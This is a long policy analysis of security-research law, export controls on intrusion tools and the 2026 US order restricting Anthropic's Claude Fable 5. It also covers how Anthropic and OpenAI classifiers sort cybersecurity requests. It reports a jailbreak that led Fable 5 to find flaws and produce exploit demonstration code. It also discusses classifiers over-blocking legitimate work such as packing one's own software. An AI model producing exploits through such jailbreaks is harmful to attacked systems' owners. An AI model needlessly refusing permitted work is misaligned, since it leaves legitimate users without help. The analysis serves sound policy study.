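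In November 2024 Germany's justice ministry published a draft law on security research. Access would not count as unauthorized if a researcher intended to find a flaw and report it to someone able to fix it, and if the access was necessary for that purpose. The governing coalition collapsed the same week, and the draft lapsed. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised legal certainty for security research in its founding agreement.

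British security minister Dan Jarvis promised a statutory defence for researchers on 3 December 2025, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025). In May 2026, the government announced that it would amend the Computer Misuse Act. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cited unnamed sources who said the defence would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, so they could not confirm it was real. They would also have to do the work personally, and the plans did not address whether scans by AI agents would count.

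Only British nationals with a specific accreditation could use the defence. About 300 people, roughly 0.4% of the country's skilled cybersecurity workforce, hold that accreditation. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record that a rule tied to certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Officials worry that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover, and the Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. The plan covers only scanning, so it would not help a publisher of a password-recovery tool who fears prosecution under section 3A.

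The CyberUp Campaign, an industry group, wants courts to look at conduct instead. Computer Weekly's *CyberUK 2026* (2026) describes its proposed four-part defence. Under an earlier version, courts would have considered whether an act's benefits outweighed its harm, whether it was proportionate, whether the person meant well, and whether they were competent. Such a test could cover hobbyists and academics without the right certificate, but researchers could not be sure before starting work that they would pass it. According to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*, the government has confirmed that the reform will be part of a forthcoming National Security Bill, which had not become law by July 2026.

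### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN General Assembly adopted a new cybercrime treaty in December 2024, and countries began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect after 40 of them ratify it. Its article on tools, Article 11, closely follows Article 6 of the Budapest Convention. Article 11 covers programs designed or adapted primarily for crime, requires criminal intent, and excludes authorized testing and the protection of systems. The publisher of the password-recovery tool would therefore be equally safe under either treaty.

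Security researchers object more to the treaty's other articles. Countries must outlaw intentional access to a system without right, but they may choose whether the offence also requires dishonest intent or the breach of a security measure. A country that requires neither could prosecute someone who looked at an exposed database in order to report it. In a February 2024 open letter published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, researchers and civil-society groups asked negotiators to protect good-faith research explicitly. The final text encourages countries to recognise the contribution of security researchers, but only as far as their own laws allow. The Budapest Convention gives countries the same choice over intent, so this weakness predates the new treaty.

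Critics also object to a power in Article 28 that lets authorities order anyone with knowledge of a system to help them search it. They fear a government could use this to make an engineer or researcher reveal an unpatched flaw. The treaty requires safeguards for human rights but leaves each country to set most of them in its own law.

Some governments are already changing their laws to fit the treaty. In mid-2026 Malaysia's parliament passed a cybercrime bill intended to meet the country's obligations under both conventions (Sallehuddin and Rahim, *Malaysian parliament passes Bill to prosecute complex cyber threats better*, 2026). Article 19 and two other civil-society groups warned in Aliran's *The Cybercrimes Bill is a threat to freedom of expression* (2026) that the bill endangered journalists and human rights defenders.

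## Export controls on intrusion tools

Criminal law applies after someone has made, shared or used an attack tool, whereas export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain products, or the knowledge to make them, to another country. Whether it needs a licence depends mostly on what the product is designed to do, who will receive it and where it is going. Governments created these controls for weapons and civilian goods with military uses, then extended them to hacking tools after activists and journalists showed that Western companies had sold spyware to repressive governments.

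### The 2013 Wassenaar entry

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each member has to write the lists into its own law and issue its own licences. In December 2013 the members added an entry on "intrusion software".

A program counts as intrusion software if it passes two tests. First, its maker must have specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures, such as the isolation of untrusted code. Second, it must extract data, change data, or alter the "standard execution path" of another program so that it runs instructions from outside. Most working exploits pass both tests. The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, DRM and software for tracking lost devices. Sony BMG's XCP, copy-protection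 software that hid files on customers' computers, might have met the definition without the DRM exclusion.

The members controlled the systems and software that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, such as the console from which a police force runs spyware on suspects' phones. They also controlled technical information ("technology" in export law) for developing intrusion software. They did not control intrusion software itself. Doing so could have required a licence for every researcher who sent an exploit to a foreign vendor. A spyware company therefore needed a licence to export the console or to teach a customer how to write new spyware, but not to export the spyware installed on the phone.

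In the 2014 paper *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*, Sergey Bratus and three co-authors argued that altering a program's execution path is an ordinary engineering method. Programmers use it to repair software while it runs and to add security checks to other companies' products. A program can also take countless paths depending on its input, so it is unclear which one is "standard". They also worried about the controls on tools that generate intrusion software, since researchers automate exploit writing to learn which flaws are dangerous.

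The definition's first test partly answers this objection, because a repair tool does not usually need to evade antivirus software. But the test does not help a researcher whose exploit must defeat a device's protections to prove that a flaw is serious.

### The failed US proposal and the 2017 changes

On 20 May 2015 the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), proposed a rule to implement the 2013 entry. The rule would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, and BIS would by default have refused licences for products that supported rootkits or exploits for undisclosed flaws.

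The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received almost 300 comments on its proposal. According to its *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters argued that the entries covered more than their drafters had intended and placed a licensing burden on legitimate transactions. Many also warned that the control on technical information could cripple research. A company might have needed a licence before its American and foreign engineers could discuss an unpublished exploit. BIS dropped the proposal, and the United States went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate the entry itself.

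The members published three significant changes in December 2017:

- **Command and control.** The entry now covers tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software. The 2013 wording, "operation" and "communication with", could have covered a laboratory program that merely exchanges data with captured malware.
- **Disclosure and response.** The control on technical information no longer applies to information that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
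- **Updates.** The entry excludes products that only provide basic software updates.

The second change removed the most obvious conflict with coordinated disclosure, but it applies only to technical information, not to the software that delivers or controls an exploit.

### The US rule and License Exception ACE

BIS published a rule in October 2021 and finalized it in May 2022. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the government's online text of section 740.22, showed no later amendment as of August 2026. The rule uses the following codes for intrusion tools.

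| Code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4A005 | Systems and equipment for generating, commanding and controlling, or delivering intrusion software |
| 4D004 | Software for the same purposes |
| 4D001.a | Software for developing or producing the items above |
| 4E001.a | Technical information for developing, producing or using any of the items above |
| 4E001.c | Technical information for developing intrusion software itself |

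A separate group of codes covers systems that tap a national or large regional internet network and search its traffic for information about individuals.

Many security tools fall outside all of these codes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* confirm that the codes do not cover exploits and that published software is not subject to the export regulations. Anyone can therefore send an open-source attack tool abroad without a licence. Commercial penetration-testing products often encrypt their data, which puts them under older encryption rules. The new codes mostly affect unpublished tools without encryption, parts of a product's source code, and private know-how.

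License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports) lets a company send these items to most of the world without applying for a licence. Its scope depends largely on two definitions. Vulnerability disclosure means "identifying, reporting, or communicating a vulnerability to, or analyzing a vulnerability with" people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with people who have the same responsibility. Bug bounty organisers, system administrators and company response teams can all qualify. A researcher who is only curious about an exploit does not, although research intended for publication may be exempt on other grounds.

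The exception is limited by country, user and use. It never covers embargoed destinations such as Iran and North Korea. It generally excludes government users in "Country Group D", which consists of countries the United States considers risky for reasons such as national security or weapons proliferation. In subgroups D:1 and D:5, both of which include China, it also excludes most private users.

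The last limit, which applies everywhere, is that a company may not rely on ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect information or systems "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". This makes authorization part of export law. A seller must act on what it knows and on warning signs it should have noticed, but it does not have to see a signed scope for every test.

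### One tool, three recipients

Suppose a US company sells a penetration-testing program that delivers exploits and then controls the machines they compromise. The program is unpublished and contains no encryption, so code 4D004 applies. The table does not cover sanctions or other export rules.

| Recipient | Licence needed? | Deciding clause of section 740.22 |
|---|---|---|
| A private security firm in France | No | Paragraph (a), which permits the export because no restriction in (c) applies |
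| A government ministry in China | Yes | Paragraph (c)(2), on government users |
| A private company's response team in China, for use in handling an intrusion | No | Paragraph (c)(4)(ii), on disclosure and incident response |

If the French firm told the seller that it planned to break into a competitor, paragraph (c)(5) would rule out the exception. The Chinese ministry could not avoid the restriction by calling its work incident response, because paragraph (c)(3) applies the limits on governments to that work too. Paragraph (c)(2)(ii) lets national response teams receive the tool in a few Group D places that have better relations with the United States, including Israel and Taiwan.

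The third result depends on who the responder works for and why they want the tool. A telephone company in which the Chinese government holds 25% of the voting shares counts as a government user, so its response team would need a licence. A bank is not a government user and could receive the tool even without an incident, under paragraph (c)(4)(i). But an ordinary private company that only wanted to improve its security would need a licence, according to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance.

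In a similar BIS example, a US specialist trains the response team of a corporate partner in a D:1 country. The training needs no licence if only the partner's staff attend, but needs one if the partner also invites a few government officials.

This separation between companies and governments can fail after the export. An American researcher can lawfully explain an exploit to a private Chinese vendor so it can fix its product, but China's publication rules then require the vendor to report the flaw to the government.

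### The EU regulation and the Pall Mall Process

The European Union added the Wassenaar entry to its control list at the end of 2014. Its current dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, also covers unlisted "cyber-surveillance items", which it defines as products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data and communications. Under Article 5, an exporter needs a licence for such an item if national authorities warn that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that discovers such a risk through its own checks must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

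The EU rule depends on possible effects on people, while the American end-use clause depends on whether the computer's owner gave permission. A police force that secretly installs spyware on a dissident's phone violates both standards, but a state telephone company that monitors its own network to find dissidents may have the owner's permission and still violate human rights.

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to deal with the wider market in commercial hacking tools. It brings together governments, companies and civil-society groups, and covers spyware, hacking for hire and the trade in exploits, which Wassenaar does not control. In April 2025 more than 20 governments endorsed a voluntary code of practice for states, pledging to oversee their own use of such tools and to consider export controls and other measures against irresponsible sellers. Israel,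 home to several leading spyware companies, was not among its first supporters.

### Whether the controls reduced misuse

There is little evidence that any of these controls reduced misuse. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, found that at least 74 governments obtained commercial spyware or digital forensics tools between 2011 and 2023. The 2013 entry did not end the market, but nobody knows how large the market would have been without it.

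Governments have used the controls against particular sellers. Italy withdrew the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team in 2016. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But customers who lose one supplier can often find another, including in countries with weaker controls.

BIS measured the burden on exporters more carefully than the benefit. Using 2020 data for existing product codes, it counted 980 shipments worth about $39 million, of which 120 would have needed a licence under the new limits. These figures do not show whether anyone would have misused the products in those 120 shipments.

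Licensing has even less effect on criminals like the Gentlemen, who adapt published exploits and do not apply for licences. At best, it can restrict sales by companies that authorities can find and penalise.

### Whether an AI model's answer is an export

The rules become harder to apply when the customer never receives a program. In one example from BIS's guidance, a tester runs penetration-testing software from a server in the United States against a foreign client's network. The tester has not exported the software, so the test needs no licence. A hosted AI model works similarly, because the user sends a prompt and gets an answer while the model stays on the provider's computers.

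BIS took the same view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Members of Congress evidently thought that covering remote use would require a new law. In January 2026, the House passed a bill "to provide for control of remote access", which appears in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not voted on it by late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

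BIS has since used its existing chip controls to restrict one kind of remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule depends on how a data centre uses the chips and does not cover the answers a model gives an ordinary user.

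Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that a government might try to control:

- **The weights.** These are the numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. They fit the law's idea of technology best. But the weights of a hosted model never leave the provider's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect the provider's foreign employees.
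- **The answers.** Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An answer could meet that definition.
- **Access.** A rule could treat any foreign use of the model as an export, whatever the user asks. This is the broadest approach and has the weakest support in existing rules.

Code 4E001.c, which covers unpublished technical information for developing intrusion software, might apply to a model's answers. If a model taught a foreign user to build a new exploit, its provider might be exporting controlled technology and need a licence. The provider would not need one under this code to supply a finished exploit, because BIS does not control exploits. Even on this reading, the ACE licence exception would cover most private users outside the restricted countries, and answers drawn from published material would need no licence.

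The existing rules therefore cover at most some answers, and the case for treating all access as an export is weak. The US government nevertheless took that view in June 2026.

### The order on Claude Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order did not allow agencies to require licensing or advance approval, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes.

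Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company would comply by switching off both models for everyone. The company had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans.

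Lutnick relied on two legal provisions:

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

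Press accounts of the letter seem to disagree about its reasons. Bloomberg's report, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), said Lutnick gave no basis for needing the restrictions. Reuters, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that he feared use by foreign military intelligence. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named the risk without giving the facts behind it. Anthropic complained in its statement that the letter contained no specific details, which supports this reading.

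The underlying dispute was over how much a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 model added to what attackers could already do. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a method that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company argued that this method had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, described the jailbreak as enabling a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The government did not publish the technical evidence, so outsiders could not tell which description was right.

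Four members of Congress from both parties pressed the Commerce Department on the same point in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had similar abilities and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. They also asked whether officials had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires.

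Reports had linked the order to a warning from Amazon's chief executive. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that an "is informed" letter did not need one. His explanation covers the second provision but does not clearly cover the first.

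Legal scholars also pointed out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, yet his order covered nearly every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether using a model "releases" its technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology, and Fable users see neither the weights nor the source code.

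The government's best reply is that access to a model may eventually reveal what its weights contain, if distillation can reproduce much of the model's ability. In distillation, a rival lab collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. But ordinary programs carry a similar risk, because an engineer can partly reconstruct source code from a finished program. The export rules still do not treat showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein considers the order's legal framework at least plausible on its face, but thinks a ban on all foreign access could be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

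No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations without a licence, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and announced in a post that "a license is no longer required" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Legion then dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

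The order cut off American hospitals and security teams along with foreign spies, which showed how poorly a restriction based on nationality fits a service with users everywhere. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, argued that the order had hurt defenders and helped Chinese competitors, though either effect is hard to measure over 18 days. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds for models of concern, using an existing temporary category in the export rules. Developers would then know in advance which abilities require a licence.

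### The limits on GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's restrictions looked similar to customers but had a different legal status. On 26 June 2026, the company released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited the release at the government's request while they worked together on the framework in the June executive order. It cited no licence requirement or other legal order, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners".

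The government cleared the models for wide release in early July after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested them (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). OpenAI had accepted a delay of less than two weeks without a binding order.

The request was legally voluntary, but OpenAI received it while Anthropic's most powerful models were still under an export order. Kessler linked the two when a member of Congress asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate. According to S&P Global, he replied that developers had now seen that BIS could restrict a model if its maker stayed outside the voluntary framework.

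## How AI providers sort cybersecurity requests

Claude Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July 2026, the day after the Commerce Department withdrew its licence requirement. Anthropic published a detailed list at the relaunch of the cybersecurity requests it wants the model's classifiers to block or allow. The list puts obfuscation and packing in the most restricted category.

A provider's written policy and its classifiers can sort the same request differently. What Anthropic's usage policy allows depends mainly on whether a system's owner gave permission, but a classifier can rarely check this and has to rely on what the request looks like. OpenAI's rules have a similar split.

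### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic sorts requests from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless.

| Category | Examples | Anthropic's reason | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data, defense evasion | Attackers gain far more than defenders, and the risk is high | Block everything |
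| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other models miss | Professionals do this work daily, but it imitates an attack | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Use tends towards defense | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
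| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs, reverse engineering malware | The work improves security and offers little or no chance of abuse | Allow, and treat any block as a probable error |

An action can fall into the prohibited category for any one of three reasons: it has little direct defensive benefit, it is overtly criminal, or it contributes to very serious harm. The category therefore includes both ransomware and methods that Anthropic acknowledges defenders use regularly, such as defense evasion and moving data out of a network.

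Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful cases of high-risk dual use differ in context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A court can answer this question by looking at a penetration tester's contract, as one did for the German tester in 2009. Fable 5's classifiers can't reliably check a contract, so they block both testers and attackers.

Anthropic puts exploit development and weaponization in the same category, with no separate entry for a proof of concept (PoC). It blocks the automatic generation of exploits because attackers can sometimes build them from a public report or a patch. This means the company does not have to define where a PoC ends and a weaponized exploit begins, which the security industry has not agreed on. But a researcher who wants a harmless demonstration for a bug report gets the same refusal as someone preparing an attack.

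Anthropic leaves some related subjects outside these classifiers, including game modding and cheating, solving CAPTCHAs, and fraud without malware, though other classifiers screen some of them. DRM appears in neither the four categories nor the exclusions, so it is unclear from the list how a request for help removing copy protection from a film would be classified. Anthropic also warns that the classifiers might change as it learns from their use.

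### Obfuscation and packing as defense evasion

The entry on defense evasion, in the prohibited category, covers bypassing antivirus and monitoring software, obfuscation, packing, misusing a computer's built-in tools to avoid detection, hindering investigators and tampering with logs. It does not specify whose program someone wants to obfuscate or pack, or why.

Read literally, the entry covers a game studio that wants to protect its own product, since Anthropic intends the classifiers to block every prohibited request. The heading suggests a narrower meaning. The other items in the entry all involve hiding from the people who protect a computer, whereas a studio that hides a licence check from pirates is not evading antivirus software or an investigator. None of Anthropic's published rules mentions commercial software protection, so they do not settle which meaning it intends.

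Anthropic classes discussion of widely known practices as benign if schools teach them or they appear in textbooks or on Wikipedia, so explaining what a packer does should be acceptable. It is unclear whether requests to write or apply a packer are also acceptable.

When Fable 5 blocks a studio's request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that may still help. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* defines prohibited use on those models as activity that is "almost always used maliciously" and has little or no legitimate defensive application. Its examples are ransomware code and mass data theft. Packing hardly fits that definition, because many honest developers pack their software. The classification matters to professionals because verified access on Opus and Sonnet lifts blocks on dual-use work but not on prohibited work.

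The list treats reading hidden code very differently from hiding it. An antivirus analyst may ask Fable 5 to help take apart a packed trojan, because the list classes malware reverse engineering as benign. An antivirus developer who wants freshly packed samples to test a detector is asking for something prohibited. The benign entry mentions only malware, although a pirate who strips the protection from a game does much the same technical work as the analyst. Often nobody can tell whether a packed file is malware until someone has unpacked it, so a model that helped only with confirmed malware would be of limited use.

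### The asymmetry argument

Anthropic's case for the prohibited category has four steps:

1. Every security capability can help both attackers and defenders.
2. The listed actions help attackers far more than they help defenders.
3. These actions can cause great harm, and they appear frequently in real attacks.
4. The classifiers should therefore block all such requests, whoever makes them.

The last step also depends on an assumption about who is asking. Suppose that a share p of the people making a request are attackers, that helping an attacker does an average harm of H, and that helping anyone else does an average good of B. Blocking the request is then worthwhile if pH > (1 − p)B. The share of attackers must exceed about 2% if H is 50 times B, or a third if H is only twice B.

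The argument succeeds easily for ransomware, because B is close to zero and most people who want working code are criminals. Obfuscation is a harder case because all three quantities are in dispute.

The size of B depends on who counts as a defender. A security team that guards a network only occasionally has reason to obfuscate anything, mainly to test whether its monitoring would detect it. Software companies obfuscate code routinely, and more than half of Android apps contain obfuscated code. Anthropic compares attackers with defenders, which leaves out developers who are neither. These developers could use the help, since most of those in Wermke and colleagues' test failed to protect a realistic app.

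The harm from obfuscation is also uncertain. Obfuscation gives other code more time before someone detects or understands it, but does not itself break into a computer or encrypt files, so the harm depends on what that code does. With ransomware, the extra time can seriously harm the victim, which is the best reason for putting defense evasion on the list.

Packing is almost as common in harmless software as in malware, so Anthropic's point that the listed actions are frequent in real attacks is little help in estimating p. A technique can appear in most attacks even though most of the people who use it are honest.

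However, people who ask an AI model for a packer may differ from people who pack software in general. A studio can buy Enigma Protector or switch on ProGuard, so someone who wants a model to write a new packer may want one that antivirus products don't recognize, and custom packers do make detection harder. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from October 2025, describes Russian-speaking criminals who used ChatGPT while developing tools to run code stealthily and steal credentials. The report shows that attackers ask for such help, but it doesn't show their share of these requests, which only a provider could measure from its own records.

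The argument therefore supports blocking requests to hide a program from antivirus software. It gives much weaker support to blocking requests to protect a product from copying, because the benefit is larger and the harm is less direct. A narrower entry could name the purpose as well as the technique, but a criminal could then describe ransomware as a product that needs protection.

### Uplift and the Log4Shell example

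Anthropic uses a different criterion for vulnerability finding. It wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other models can find, but to refuse "high-uplift" searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. If many models can already find a flaw, blocking one more mainly prevents people from fixing it. Finding flaws is central to defensive work, and Anthropic cites a long-held view in the security community that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. It makes an exception for very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify.

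Anthropic's draft scale for rating failures of its safeguards measures uplift as "capability gain", with a score of up to 4. The top score requires output at the level of a domain expert, or a significant acceleration of experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output scores lower, because an attacker who has to sort good results from bad needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

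Log4Shell, the logging-library flaw from 2021, now scores zero for capability gain because every scanner detects it. A zero on this measure puts an incident in the lowest band, "informational", regardless of its other features. An incident in which a model found Log4Shell today would therefore be rated informational, even though the model's output would be the same as if it had found the flaw in 2021.

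This makes uplift a better guide to danger than the name of a technique, but harder to apply. When a user asks a model to check a file for flaws, nobody knows yet whether the file contains an obscure one. The classifiers can also screen the model's answer, but they would still have to judge whether another model could have found the same flaw, and that may change whenever a competitor releases a new model.

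In the dispute that led to the June export order, researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models named in Anthropic's test of the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. By Anthropic's own criterion, Fable 5 therefore provided almost no uplift.

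Although the reported technique offered little uplift, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it in more than 99% of cases, accepting that the change would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. It did this while the export order was in force and it was working with the government on the evidence.

Comparing models against a baseline of "widely available" ones also makes each company's restrictions depend on what its competitors release. If one company releases a model that finds obscure flaws for anyone, similar models provide less uplift, and other companies have less reason to restrict theirs. This reasoning is sound for a single decision, since a refusal achieves little once the ability is available elsewhere, but it can let the least careful company set the standard for the whole industry.

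Anthropic does not apply this test to obfuscation. If it did, helping a developer configure ProGuard would count as almost no uplift, because the tool is free, while writing a new packer that no antivirus product recognizes could count as much more. The evidence on how well models do this is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged a 98% success rate on simulated network attacks and 91% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 56% on evasion. Those tests date from the model's release in the summer, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

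### The safety margin

A classifier will sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes allow harmful ones. Anthropic sets its classifiers to err towards blocking, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It calls the band of requests that are blocked but probably harmless the safety margin.

Much of the low-risk dual-use category falls inside the margin, so Anthropic blocks a large fraction of requests that it does not consider highly concerning. Some benign requests fall inside it too. A wider margin catches more harmful requests and limits the damage when someone gets past the classifiers, because a small failure is likely to let through only requests in the margin.

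Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the extra blocks to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. In the inequality above, Anthropic is acting as though H is so large that even a small p justifies a block.

OpenAI made a similar decision with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cybersecurity activity than those on previous models, and users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex can easily retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Neither company treats this level of strictness as permanent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later change that made Fable 5's biology classifier block far fewer harmless requests.

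Because of the margin, what Anthropic means by "packing" matters less in practice. Even if Anthropic meant to exempt commercial protection, a studio's request would use the same words as a prohibited one and might not look clearly safe. A written exemption would help the studio only if Anthropic also trained the classifiers to recognize exempt requests.

### A usage policy based on authorization

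The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* in force since 12 November 2026 lists eight forbidden activities under the heading of compromising computers and networks. Six are forbidden only without authorization. For example, users may not look for or exploit vulnerabilities, or bypass antivirus and monitoring tools, without the system owner's permission. The entries on malware and on denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until it stops working, contain no such condition.

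An exemption applies to the whole list. The section "does not prohibit security research, testing, or tool development" if the work is legal and the user either owns or operates the system, has its owner's authorization, or stays within the scope of an authorized bug bounty program or a vulnerability disclosure policy. These conditions closely match the documents that professional testers already use, so a tester with a signed scope can tell from the policy whether their work is allowed.

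The classifiers are stricter in some cases and looser in others.

| Request | Usage policy | Fable 5 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| A company packs its own program | Allowed | Unclear, but may block |
| A red team builds test malware with its client's permission | Allowed if legal | Should block |
| A stranger looks for well-known flaws in a company's website without permission | Forbidden | May allow |
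| A gang writes ransomware | Forbidden | Should block |

Anthropic acknowledges the difference in its policy, writing that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation of the Usage Policy". A red team may be refused without having done anything wrong. An answer from the model is not permission, either. The stranger in the table breaks the policy even if Fable 5 helps, and Anthropic may later warn them, slow their service or suspend their account.

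The section on computer systems in Anthropic's policy does not name obfuscation, packing, DRM or proof-of-concept exploits. The sections that matter more for copy protection and games forbid users from infringing intellectual property, breaking any applicable law (including section 1201 in the United States), and circumventing the "guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". A cheat for an online game usually breaks the game's terms, so the policy may forbid a request that Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers do not flag.

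A rule based on authorization fits both criminal law and professional practice, and it treats packing one's own software as ordinary, which it usually is. However, Anthropic often cannot tell whether a user is authorized until after the model has answered, if at all. The classifiers act before then, but they have much poorer information to work with.

### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI publishes the core of its Cyber Abuse Policy in the help pages for Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products. The policy forbids using OpenAI's services to help compromise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. The ban covers dual-use work done with malicious intent, without proper permission, or beyond the limits of that permission.

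This definition combines effect, intent and authorization, and any one of the last three conditions is enough to turn a dual-use activity into abuse. A hired tester who secretly plans to sell the client's data has authorization but also malicious intent. The German programmer who found the password in Modern Solution's software may have meant well, but he had no authorization from the database's owner. The definition also distinguishes between the two users of Enigma Protector. Capcom used it to protect its own game and compromised nobody's system, while the Gentlemen gang used it to help its ransomware compromise systems.

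For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also considers how much of the work the model does by itself, a criterion mostly absent from Anthropic's list. Ordinary users may ask for help with cybersecurity education, debugging, automating a company's security operations and "human-led identification of vulnerabilities in code", such as checking whether one function contains a flaw. The policy forbids malicious uses, such as developing and indiscriminately deploying advanced malware. It also restricts dangerous dual-use research, such as long autonomous searches for vulnerabilities and linked exploits against other people's live systems.

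OpenAI bases this line on the attacks it fears most, naming three: an intrusion into industrial control systems, an attack that spreads by itself through a flaw in widely used software, and a theft of billions of dollars from international banks. It argues that a model gives meaningful help with such attacks only over dozens to hundreds of steps, so a single bad answer matters less than a long series of them.

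That reasoning works better for a complete intrusion than for packing. A gang that already has working ransomware may need a model's help only to keep antivirus products from recognizing it. A few answers might provide that help, without a long autonomous operation. OpenAI's description of the policy does not mention obfuscation or packing, so it is unclear how its monitors treat such requests.

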